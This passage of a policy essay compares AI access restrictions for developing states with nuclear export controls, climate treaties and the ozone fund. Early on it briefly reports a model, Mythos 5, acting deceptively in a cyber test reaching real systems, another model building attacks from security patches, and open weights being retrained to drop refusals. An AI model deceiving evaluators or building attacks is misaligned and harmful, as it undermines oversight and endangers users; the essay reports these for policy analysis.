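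Excluded states still receive some of the benefit. If a bank in Frankfurt finds a flaw in a widely used database and the maker repairs it, a bank in Dhaka can install the repair. But nobody in Frankfurt will examine the software that Bangladesh's tax authority wrote for itself. Repairs also create a danger for people who install them late. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 analyzed published security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. It identified what the fixes were for and built successful attacks on six recent versions, at about $1,000 each. The same approach failed against Chrome. Countries where many people use old phones or pay for data by the megabyte are likely to be more exposed to such attacks.

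Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that progress in open models has made restrictions on Mythos pointless. That claim is too strong if the restrictions give defenders several months, since a large bank can repair a great deal in that time. Progress in open models is a better argument against restrictions that, like the June order, keep out defenders as well as attackers.

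Access has risks too. In July, AISI saw Mythos 5 act deceptively in a cyber test that reached real people and systems. A government with three security specialists might be unwise to run such a model on a live network. It would probably benefit more from access with support from outside experts, or from a shared regional team, than from access alone.

### Does exclusion slow diffusion or redirect it?

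Exclusion could slow the spread of AI by denying states the inputs they need. It could also lead them to use Chinese and other open models with fewer controls. Both can happen at once, because the first effect mainly concerns building models and the second concerns using them.

The distribution of chips supports the first forecast. Every leading open-weight model named above came from a company in China or the United States, where most of the computing power is. But money and talent are concentrated there too, so export rules and closed institutions are not necessarily the cause. China's progress is some evidence against the view that restricting chips keeps a state from developing advanced AI. The United States has restricted China's access to chips more than that of almost any developing state, yet Chinese companies are only months behind American ones. They might have caught up without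 the controls, but this is difficult to test.

Evidence about use is patchier. Microsoft, which sells competing products, estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Outside China, DeepSeek's share was highest in countries such as Belarus, Cuba and Russia, where American services are restricted or unavailable. This matches the second forecast for outright denial. In most of Africa, however, American chatbots were available, DeepSeek was free, and Huawei helped promote it. The estimates predate the June order, so they cannot show how users responded to it.

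Two regional projects suggest that exclusion from safety institutions has little to do with which AI model developers choose. Singapore belongs to the Network and has good relations with the United States, but in 2025 its national AI programme built a version of its model for Southeast Asian languages on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In Latin America, which has no member in the Network, the Chilean-led developers of Latam-GPT built on Llama, from the American company Meta. Both groups needed a capable model that they could adapt to their own languages, and each could get one regardless of its country's institutional memberships.

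India is the closest thing to a direct test because its debate immediately followed a denial of access. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year and calls to embrace open-source models. *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (Kumar) reports that the government began to plan domestically controlled AI infrastructure. The government was also asking Washington for continued access, so it seems to have wanted to add suppliers rather than replace the ones it had. Such plans can take years to affect what people use.

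Whether the open models have fewer controls depends on the kind of control, and some Chinese companies do take precautions. Moonshot reduced the hacking material in Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges, though it might have done better without Moonshot's precaution.

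Evaluations of the earlier GLM-5.2 are less encouraging. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks given to it by the non-profit SaferAI. CAISI found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but that it might resist manipulation better than other Chinese open models.

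Refusals offer limited protection because someone who has a model's weights can often train it to stop refusing. Once the weights are released, the developer also cannot watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model. This is as true of Amazon's Ergo as of Kimi, so whether a model is open or closed matters more for safety than whether it is Chinese or American. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would not have bound Moonshot.

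### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The best-known attempt to slow a dangerous technology by restricting supplies started after India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. The following year, seven supplier governments, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London and agreed on common conditions for nuclear exports. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. In 1992 the members agreed that, apart from the five recognised nuclear powers, they would supply reactors and fuel only to states that opened all their nuclear activities to international inspectors.

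Being denied nuclear supplies set back India's power program. Canada withdrew from a power plant in Rajasthan, and Indian engineers finished its second reactor years late. The United States had promised fuel for a plant at Tarapur but stopped sending it after Congress passed a stricter export law in 1978, so India turned to France. This history makes Krishnan's interest in a promise that supplies will continue once they start easier to understand. By 2008 India's reactors were running at around half capacity for lack of uranium, partly because India had been slow to open its own mines.

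Yet India did not give up its weapons or accept inspection of all its sites. It learned to build reactors without foreign help and tested five more devices in 1998. The suppliers also tried to shut out Pakistan, but the engineer A. Q. Khan brought centrifuge designs home from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his buyers ordered parts piece by piece from European firms. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, outside the suppliers' control.

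In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule on inspections, after the United States had lobbied for three years. India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its pause in nuclear testing. Within four years its reactors were running at nearly 80 per cent of capacity, mostly because India could now import uranium. Pakistan has never received a similar exemption. India's size and its value to Washington as a counterweight to China helped greatly to secure the exemption, so other governments could reasonably conclude that strategic importance mattered more than obeying the rules. India has also applied to join the group, but the group decides by consensus and China objects.

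The comparison with AI works best for chips. Like uranium and centrifuges, chips are physical objects that a government can count, and even fewer companies make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the suppliers control, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Like Trager and colleagues, he would tie access to advanced chips to certified AI regulation. He adds that the case for this would be much weaker if training became far more efficient or if developers could spread a training run over many sites. Both changes have begun. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey note that methods for training across several data centres have matured quickly since 2023, though nobody has shown that the newest ones work for the largest models.

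The comparison with plutonium largely fails for model weights. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium, which is dangerous to handle, and inspectors can detect missing material by weighing the stock. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft, and the thief can make more copies at almost no cost. Producing plutonium also requires a reactor and a chemical plant, so suppliers were able to slow India for decades by withholding equipment and fuel. A state that receives an open-weight model needs only enough chips to run it, far fewer than it would need to train one. Restricting chips could therefore still delay a country that wants to build a frontier model, but it would do much less to stop anyone from using a model that is already public.

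## Climate treaties: who takes part and how much they must do

Unlike the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which worked by excluding states, climate negotiators have tried to include every state, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted. Nearly every government has joined the UN framework convention of 1992, whose members meet each year at a conference of the parties, or COP. The climate record is therefore better evidence of how near-universal participation affects an agreement's terms than of what excluded states do.

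### Why more members may mean weaker terms

An agreement has breadth if it covers many states and depth if it requires a lot of them. A government that dislikes a policy will often join only if the others soften it, so adding reluctant states may weaken the terms for everyone. A small group of willing states can agree to do more, but it may leave out states that cause much of the problem.

A rough way to compare narrow and broad agreements is to multiply the share of world emissions an agreement covers by the cut it requires and by the proportion of that cut its members deliver. Suppose a few willing countries produce 30 per cent of emissions, agree to cut them by 50 per cent and deliver 90 per cent of that cut. World emissions fall by 13.5 per cent. If a second agreement covers 95 per cent of emissions but requires a cut of only 15 per cent, and its members deliver 70 per cent of it, world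 emissions fall by about 10 per cent, which is less than under the narrow agreement.

Leakage can reverse this ranking. If a steelmaker closes a furnace in a member country and opens one elsewhere, part of the narrow agreement's cut disappears. The two agreements achieve the same reduction when about 26 per cent of the narrow one's cut leaks, and at 50 per cent the narrow one achieves less than 7 per cent. The wide agreement has little leakage because there are few places outside it for emissions to move to. Christoph Böhringer, Edward Balistreri and Thomas Rutherford (2012) compared twelve economic models of rich countries acting alone and found leakage of 5 to 19 per cent, with an average of 12. At 12 per cent, the narrow agreement would still cut emissions more, by 11.9 per cent compared with 10.

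The calculation wrongly treats its numbers as independent. A country may deliver less, or refuse to join, if its competitors have no duties. The United States made this argument against the Kyoto Protocol.

### Kyoto: targets for rich states only

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, set binding emissions targets for nearly forty industrialised countries. Together they were to bring their emissions about 5 per cent below the 1990 level on average over 2008 to 2012. Developing countries took part in the talks but received no targets. In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments had already agreed that states have "common but differentiated responsibilities", since rich countries had caused most of the warming and could better afford to deal with it. In 1997 the average American was responsible for about twenty times as much carbon dioxide as the average Indian.

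The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 that July against any treaty that set targets for rich countries without also binding developing ones in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it. President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001, objecting that it exempted 80 per cent of the world, including China and India, and would cost too much. The effect of the exemption is hard to separate from that of the cost, because targets for China would have eased the worry about competition but not made American cuts any cheaper.

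The American refusal gave Russia unusual power. The protocol could take effect only once rich countries with 55 per cent of that group's 1990 emissions had ratified it. The United States had about 36 per cent and Russia about 17, so the others could not reach the threshold without one of them. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization.

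Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen (2016) found that all 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first period complied, although nine of them had to buy emission credits from abroad. Much of this compliance was due to the collapse of Soviet-era industry in the 1990s and the financial crisis of 2008. This supports Downs and colleagues' warning that good compliance may mean only that a rule demanded little. Canada, which faced a demanding target, announced its withdrawal in December 2011. Japan and Russia declined targets for the second period, which covered less than 15 per cent of world emissions.

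The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006 but had no target, because the list of countries with targets still reflected the economy of 1992. Qatar and Singapore, which had become some of the richest countries in the world, had no targets either.

The Kyoto Protocol exempted developing states from binding emissions targets, as most of them wanted. It is good evidence that exempting future emitters can make an agreement obsolete. But because developing states took part in the negotiations, it is weak evidence about how states respond to rules that others wrote.

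### Copenhagen: an accord from a small room

The Copenhagen conference of December 2009 is closer to exclusion. Early in the talks, the press obtained a draft that the Danish hosts had prepared with a few other governments, and many developing countries were furious. In the final days, fewer than thirty countries worked on a text. President Barack Obama settled the last points with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa, without the European Union in the room.

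When the hosts presented the accord to the full conference, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela objected. Some complained mainly about the secretive procedure. Tuvalu, a low-lying island state, also thought the accord's goal of limiting warming to two degrees was too weak. Because the conference decides by consensus, it could not adopt the accord and only "took note" of it.

The excluded majority largely accepted the Copenhagen Accord, although it had not written the text. More than 140 states eventually associated themselves with the accord, and many of them submitted targets or planned actions. A year later in Cancún, the conference adopted most of the accord's contents as formal decisions over Bolivia's objection.

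The accord demanded little of states, since each could choose its own contribution, and it promised developing countries $100 billion a year by 2020. The United States also applied some pressure, withholding climate aid in 2010 from Bolivia and Ecuador, which had refused to associate themselves with the accord. The number of states that signed up is therefore poor evidence that they considered the procedure fair.

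Four of the five governments that negotiated the accord were from the Global South, counting China, while the wealthy EU had to accept what they agreed. Small negotiating groups can exclude rich states too, and including a few large developing countries does not give small states such as Tuvalu a say.

### Paris and the American withdrawals

The Paris Agreement of 2015 extended Copenhagen's method to nearly every state. Each state sets its own target and is supposed to replace it with a stronger one every five years. The agreement legally requires states to submit a target and report on progress, but not to achieve the target, and its compliance committee cannot punish them.

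American politics helped shape this design. The Obama administration wanted an agreement it could join without the Senate's approval, which ruled out new binding targets. On the last day, American officials found a sentence in which developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets, and the French hosts changed "shall" to "should". Many developing states also opposed binding targets for themselves, so both sides limited how much the agreement required.

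The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that its exit from the 1992 UN climate convention is due in 2027. Iran, Libya and Yemen are the other states outside the Paris Agreement.

The UN Environment Programme expects warming of 2.6 degrees by 2100 if governments do everything they have pledged and 2.8 degrees if they continue on their current path (Borenstein, 2026, *UN projections say world is losing ground in fight to curb climate*). The 2.6-degree projection is about 0.1 degrees higher than a year earlier, partly because of the American exit and partly because of revised estimates of past emissions. Emissions rose in 124 countries in 2025, by a total of 189 million tonnes, and 70 per cent of that increase came from the United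 States.

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the same UN agency projected 3 to 3.5 degrees of warming. The drop in projected warming since then is some evidence for broad, shallow agreements, but nobody can say how much of it the Paris Agreement caused. Solar panels and batteries also became far cheaper, which would have reduced emissions under almost any treaty.

### Antalya: the failure of COP31

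COP31, which Turkey hosted and Australia helped to lead, ended on 22 November 2026, almost 48 hours late, without an overarching agreement. Its president, Murat Kurum, told the closing session, "I understand that there is no agreement on this text," according to Xinhua's *Extended COP31 concludes in Türkiye without overarching deal* (2026).

The "Antalya Pact" reaffirmed the goal of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees and proposed that electricity supply 35 per cent of the energy people use by 2035, but it did not explicitly call for a transition away from fossil fuels (Das, 2026, *COP31 ends with no major deal, divisions over fossil fuels and climate*). The EU, the UK and several states vulnerable to climate change rejected the pact in the final hours of COP31, according to Carbon Brief (2026, *COP31*). Many developing countries criticised the lack of progress on finance, including the failure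 to decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adapting to climate change.

Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for the pact's collapse. They write for Third World Network, an advocacy group that generally supports developing countries' positions, and rely heavily on unnamed sources. They say the EU threatened to walk out unless the pact mentioned a move away from fossil fuels, while many developing countries were willing to adopt it despite its weaknesses. They also report that several developing-country groups had not been consulted for two days and suspected the hosts were speaking only to rich states.

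Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 developing countries against including a fossil-fuel roadmap, but they reach this number largely by adding up the members of negotiating groups. They also report that some small island states and least developed countries supported the EU. The Global South had no common position on how demanding the pact should be.

The dispute was over whether to favor broad participation or demanding commitments. The EU and its allies preferred no pact to one they considered too weak, and the consensus rule let them block it. The harm done by their refusal is uncertain because the pact would not have forced any government to act. The conference still adopted decisions on other subjects, including support for countries struck by climate disasters, and around 80 nations signed up to the electricity target outside the formal talks.

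Governments could not agree on changes to how the convention makes decisions either, so that item passes to the next conference. allAfrica's *Guterres Laments COP31 Outcome, Urges Climate Justice From Barbados* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who was in Barbados for the Bridgetown summit when COP31 ended, accused governments of failing to match the urgency of the crisis.

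### Delegations and scientific authors

A state can have a seat at a COP but lack the staff to use it. Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP31?* (2026) analysed the provisional lists of people registered to attend in person.

| Country | Registered delegates |
|---|---|
| Turkey (host) | 2,950 |
| Brazil | 1,994 |
| Nigeria | 1,506 |
| China | 1,021 |
| Uganda | 627 |
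| United Kingdom | 255 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 4 |
| Eritrea | 3 |
| Nicaragua | 3 |
| United States | 0 |

Wealth does not explain delegation sizes well. Nigeria registered almost six times as many people as Britain, and San Marino, a rich microstate, sent only four. Some governments, including Brazil's, also give badges to campaigners and other guests, so a large delegation may contain few negotiators.

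On the last night in Antalya, negotiators were working on the pact, finance, adaptation, emission cuts, the transition for workers and the side effects of climate policy. Eritrea's three delegates could not have followed all of these. Chatterjee and Kung add that many delegations were leaving by then and that the hosts worried about losing a quorum. A government that cannot afford to change its flights may miss the final hours, when the others settle the text.

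*Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026), an analysis by the campaign coalition Kick Big Polluters Out, identified 103 corporations and industry associations with poor records on climate policy. Their delegations together outnumbered those of some highly vulnerable countries. The coalition chose whom to count, and the delegates' attendance does not prove that they influenced the talks.

Inequality also affects the science that negotiators use. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) recruits researchers to assess published work. Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar (2011) found that nearly half of the world's countries had never supplied an author. The balance has since improved. According to the IPCC, developing countries and former communist economies supplied 37 per cent of the experts chosen for its fifth assessment, 44 per cent for the sixth and 51 per cent for the seventh.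 The 664 experts chosen for the seventh come from 111 countries.

These percentages overstate the change somewhat, because the category includes China, Brazil and Russia, which have large research systems. The authors also depend on published research, and scientists have studied Europe's climate much more closely than Central Africa's. The UN's scientific panel on AI faces the same problem with evidence about AI harms in languages that few researchers test. Inviting more authors is quicker than building the laboratories and data sets they need.

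### Two tests of the trade-off

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, used a mathematical model of bargaining, not data on real treaties, to work out when the trade-off should occur. He started from an earlier model by Downs and colleagues in which eleven states, ranked by how much pollution they prefer, choose a single limit for all by majority vote. The sixth state's preference wins if all eleven vote, but if only the five that prefer the least pollution vote, the third state's preference wins and the limit is much stricter.

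Gilligan showed that this result depends on giving every member the same limit. In his model, one state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each country. His example has four willing states, which would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and one reluctant state, which would emit 2.

| | Proposing state | Each other willing state | Reluctant state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
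| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty without the reluctant state | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.47 |
| Treaty with all five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

If the treaty includes the reluctant state, most of the other states will accept stricter limits in return, because they benefit from even its modest emissions cut. The proposer uses some of this gain to relax its own limit slightly.

The reluctant state would still be better off outside, where it would enjoy cleaner air from the others' efforts. In the model, it joins only because no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts. Under Kyoto, by contrast, the United States could refuse and the others could still go ahead. Gilligan's result is therefore a good reason to doubt that reluctant members must weaken a treaty, but it does not show how to get such states to join.

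In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues coded 211 global environmental treaties and protocols for features such as numerical targets or aid, then counted the states that had ratified each one by 2006. Their statistical model adjusted for the treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

| Feature of the treaty | Associated change in ratifications |
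|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No clear effect |
| Enforcement | No clear effect |
| Procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Aid available to all members | 79% more |
| Aid for developing members | 648% more |

Targets seem to deter states from ratifying, while inspections and penalties do not. The last row means about seven and a half times as many ratifications, but adding an aid clause to a treaty would not necessarily produce that gain. Negotiators are more likely to include aid when they already expect many poor countries to join, and Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate such effects.

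The simple yes-or-no coding is a more serious limitation. Bernauer and colleagues coded Kyoto and the ozone protocol identically on every feature, though the ozone protocol worked far better. They also concede that most enforcement clauses may be nominal, in which case states had no reason to fear them. The worst conflicts between wide participation and demanding obligations may occur before there is a treaty to ratify. The Antalya Pact, for example, would not appear in such a data set because governments rejected it at the conference.

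Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups of states struggle to make a first trade agreement deep because their preferences differ, but that this trade-off between breadth and depth should not arise in later agreements between an existing bloc and outsiders. If something similar is true of safety rules, the first AI agreement would be the hardest to make both broad and demanding.

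### Climate clubs

A climate club would aim for both wide participation and demanding commitments by making it expensive to stay out. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) proposes that members commit to a minimum price on carbon dioxide, through a tax or tradable permits, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff need not match the carbon emitted in making the goods, since its purpose is to persuade governments to join.

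Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and simulated 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent. Each region joined if doing so served its economic interest. With no tariff, no region joined at any of the four carbon prices. When he started the model with Kyoto's original rich members and no penalties, the coalition always collapsed, and he concluded that Kyoto was "doomed from the start".

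| Carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if all regions join | Tariff needed |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 3% achieves all the possible gains |
| $25 | 18% | 3% achieves all the possible gains |
| $50 | 36% | 5% achieves nearly all of them |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

In his example, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining a club of the other rich countries at a price of $25 with no tariff. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion, because it would escape the members' tariffs and collect its own from countries still outside.

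The trade-off returns at a price of $100, when cutting emissions costs so much that many regions would rather pay the tariff. This is consistent with Gilligan's argument, since the club sets one minimum price for everybody. Bourany (2024) also models a club with a uniform carbon tax and finds that attracting more countries requires a lower tax.

In Nordhaus's model, some poorer regions joined much less often than others. Across the 40 versions with a tariff, South Africa joined 45 per cent of the time and India 53 per cent, the lowest rates, while the United States and the rest of sub-Saharan Africa each joined 70 per cent of the time. Joining was expensive for South Africa because its economy depends heavily on coal. Nordhaus calculated that the best carbon price for South Africa itself was $9, compared with $39 for the rest of sub-Saharan Africa, slightly above the EU's. A rule that assumed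 all African countries were reluctant to join would therefore be wrong about most of them.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, tested the idea with a more detailed model of trade. They found that a club could achieve 33 to 68 per cent of the best possible cut in emissions, depending on whether the EU started it alone, with the United States, or with the United States and China. In their model, carbon taxes at the border without the threat of wider tariffs delivered only 3.4 per cent of what ideal carbon pricing would.

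Nobody has tried a club with general tariffs. The G7 launched a body called the Climate Club in 2023, but it has no common carbon price and no penalties. The closest measure in force is the EU's border charge on the carbon in imports such as steel and cement, and many developing countries complained in Antalya about such measures. Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, but governments that regard a tariff as illegitimate might well do so, and retaliation by China or India could impose considerable costs on the members.

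### Exclusion, vetoes and AI

The climate record does not support a simple claim that excluding developing states ruins agreements. The United States rejected Kyoto and left Paris twice, Canada gave up its target, and the EU and Britain helped to block the Antalya Pact. All of them took part in the negotiations and had large influence. Developing countries have blocked progress too. Oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia have resisted voting rules that would let a majority overrule them. Copenhagen is the only one of these cases in which most states were shut out of the decisive talks, and most of those states accepted the result.

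The record does support a narrower point about duties. An agreement that exempts states whose emissions will grow can soon cover too little, and its opponents can use the exemption against it. An AI pact could repeat this mistake by binding only today's leading developers. It would have to add the UAE or India once they could host frontier training runs, and by then those countries would have a stake in staying exempt.

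An effective first agreement on AI would need fewer states than one on climate. China and the United States together produce less than half of the world's emissions, but they had about nine tenths of the computing capacity in the AI supercomputer data set described earlier. Those two governments could therefore reach a level of coverage in AI that climate negotiators took more than twenty years to reach.

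The multiplication at the start of this section also fits carbon better than AI. Cutting emissions by 10 per cent does some good even if the rest continue, whereas a single public copy of a dangerous model can undo an AI rule that mostly worked. Nordhaus notes that his model leaves out catastrophic thresholds, which would change which coalitions are stable. The worst AI risks look more like a threshold than like gradual warming.

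Gilligan's distinction may be the most useful one for drafting AI rules. States could accept different duties on reporting incidents or training staff, according to what they can afford, so reluctant members need not weaken those rules for others. A ceiling on training runs is harder to vary, since a laboratory could move to the country with the highest ceiling. The conflict between broad membership and strict rules would therefore be sharpest over such a ceiling, and a UN body that decided by consensus would give every member a veto over it, including the United States, China and Tuvalu.

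## Paying states to take part: the ozone treaty and AI benefit sharing

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Like a climate club, it made staying out expensive, but after 1990 it also paid developing states to join. China and India joined only after its members had promised to cover their costs, and every UN member state now belongs. Several researchers want AI agreements to attract states in a similar way through benefit sharing, which means offering them computing power, access to models, training or money.

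### Delays and trade limits

The ozone layer protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The main chemicals that damage it are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. According to Dialogue Earth, companies in the United States, Europe and Japan made most CFCs in 1987. Industrial countries agreed to halve their CFC production over a decade. Developing countries got ten more years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person annually.

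Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that members restricted trade with non-members to keep factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. From 1990 members could not import ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members, and a ban on products containing them, such as refrigerators, was to follow. Members also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. The proposal by Trager and colleagues to refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries would face much the same difficulty.

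The U.S. Department of State's *Cable State 29359 to Amembassy* gave American diplomats arguments to use with China and India. The diplomats were to mention the ten-year delay, warn that countries buying Chinese and Indian exports would ban these products, and say that neither government should want to look like a "pollution haven".

Neither India nor China joined the treaty at first; India did not attend the Montreal conference and China did not sign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. Both made their own CFCs and sold most of their refrigerators at home, so the treaty's trade limits threatened them less than they did an exporter like South Korea. Joining could become expensive, because hundreds of millions of their citizens did not yet own a refrigerator and Western companies held most of the patents on CFC substitutes. The 1987 treaty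 also had no fund to help them pay.

Developing countries took part in the ozone talks from the start, so they were not excluded in the way most developing states are in frontier AI. The case is therefore better evidence about how to win over a reluctant state than about how a state reacts to being shut out.

### What changed in London

When members met in London in June 1990, they already accounted for over 90 per cent of the world's production and use of the chemicals, but they worried about future growth in countries outside the treaty. The UN Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) lists delegations from 54 members and 42 non-members, including China and India. China and India could therefore bargain over the text before deciding whether to accept it.

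Members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, with the ten-year delay for developing states, and to create a Multilateral Fund. The fund would pay "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory needed a $1 million production line for a CFC substitute but would have spent $300,000 on new equipment anyway, its incremental cost would be $700,000. The agreed list of costs also covered patents, retraining and machines that factories had to scrap early. While India was still outside the treaty, Development Alternatives, an organisation in New Delhi, prepared a paper for the members on how to estimate such costs.

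The fund started with $160 million for three years. Members could add up to $80 million as more countries joined, which in practice meant $40 million each for China and India. Britain also made its own pledge conditional, offering $9 million, or $15 million if other major consumers joined. The United States was to pay a quarter of the total, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990). Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also had to pay, although the treaty classed them as developing countries, because they used too much of the chemicals per person. The treaty thus used a measurable limit to decide how to treat such countries, while people who count the Global South's members of AI institutions still disagree about whether to include them.

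Donors and recipients shared control of the fund. Each group had seven members on its Executive Committee, and the chair alternated between the groups every year. If the committee could not reach consensus, a decision needed a double majority, meaning two thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. With all fourteen members voting, that meant ten votes, including at least four from each group.

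The same rule applied when the treaty's whole membership voted on the fund, where it mainly protected the donors. If 100 developing states and 40 donors had voted, the developing states alone would have had more than two thirds of the votes. Without the second condition, which required a majority of the donors (at least 21) to agree, the developing states could have set the donors' contributions. By contrast, the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would give vetoes only to the United States and China.

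Developing states also won a safeguard that TRIPS lacks. If a state could not meet its limits because the promised money or technology had not arrived, it could notify the treaty's secretariat. Members then had to consider the case and could not start non-compliance proceedings against that state in the meantime.

Technology was the hardest subject, and the treaty succeeded without settling India's grievance over it. India wanted the treaty to compel companies to share their substitutes. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later said industrialised nations had seen this as "environmental blackmail". Under the final text, each member was to take "every practicable step" to transfer the technology on "fair and most favourable conditions". An article in The Hindu argues that India lost because China softened its position, and that companies such as DuPont then made windfall profits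 by selling patented substitutes in developing countries.

### Who joined, and what followed

The Chinese and Indian delegations said in London that they would recommend joining. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Members raised the fund to $200 million at the meeting where China announced its decision, according to Hansard (1991), the record of Britain's parliament. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* counts 13 developing countries among those that had joined since the London meeting.

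China and India probably changed their position because of the money. The ban on importing chemicals from non-members had applied since January 1990 without persuading either country to join, and both announced the change in the week that members agreed on the fund. But further trade limits were due to start in 1993, and it is hard to say whether the fund would have been enough without them.

Down To Earth's *The road ahead* reports that world production of the chemicals fell by 71 per cent between 1986 and 1995, and consumption by about 75 per cent. Industrial countries made most of those cuts, so the figures are weak evidence that the fund worked. Developing countries did not have to freeze their CFC use until July 1999, by which time the fund had paid out about $900 million, according to edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*. China and India had received the most. Better evidence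 is that China ended nearly all its CFC production in 2007 and India did so in 2008, both ahead of the 2010 deadline.

Compliance was not perfect. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace a rise of about 7,000 tonnes a year in emissions of one banned CFC, largely to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery became public and Chinese authorities acted.

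### The choice to join, in numbers

Suppose complying with an agreement costs a state 10 and brings it a benefit of 4. Joining then leaves it 6 worse off. If staying out costs it 3 in lost trade, it will still stay out, because losing 3 is better than losing 6. A payment of 3 for joining makes the two choices equal, and anything more makes joining better.

In general, the smallest payment that will persuade a state to join is its cost of complying, minus the benefit it gets from complying, minus the trade losses it would face by staying out.

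| Trade loss if the state stays out | Smallest payment needed | Position after joining, compared with no treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 |
| 5 | 1 | −5 |
| 6 or more | 0 | −6 |

A stronger trade penalty saves the donors money but shifts the cost to the joining state, as the last column shows. With no penalty, the state joins only if it is fully compensated. With a penalty of 6, it joins without compensation and is 6 worse off than if there were no agreement. It appears to join voluntarily in both cases. This is the fairness objection to trade penalties, which is strongest when the states imposing them caused most of the problem, as they did with CFCs.

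The table leaves out what the state gains from other countries' compliance. The state gets this benefit whether or not it joins, so the benefit doesn't affect its choice, but it does affect how fair the treaty is. If other countries' cuts are worth 5 to the state, then with a penalty of 3 and a payment of 3 it ends up 2 better off than with no treaty. A penalty is easier to defend when the agreement protects the states it pressures.

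A state that expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate its costs. If it convinces donors that complying costs 14 instead of 10, its payment rises from 3 to 7. The ozone fund limited this by paying for particular projects, and its committee examined each one costing more than $500,000. Donors also paid many states that might have joined for less.

### What states could receive for joining an AI agreement

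Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sort the benefits into three groups: the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, and money. They argue that making these benefits conditional on following safety rules could persuade states to join despite worries about holding back their own AI industries. The table compares six possible offers. Offers that the supplier can withdraw give it more control over misuse but make the recipient more dependent.

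| Offer | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model on the developer's computers | Yes, at once | The recipient depends on the developer and its government |
| Rented computing power | Yes, at once | Of little use without engineers and data |
| Chips | No, but it can refuse to sell newer ones | The recipient may resell them or train forbidden models |
| Training for specialists | No | They may emigrate |
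| Safety tests and expertise | No | Worth less to an economy than the other offers |
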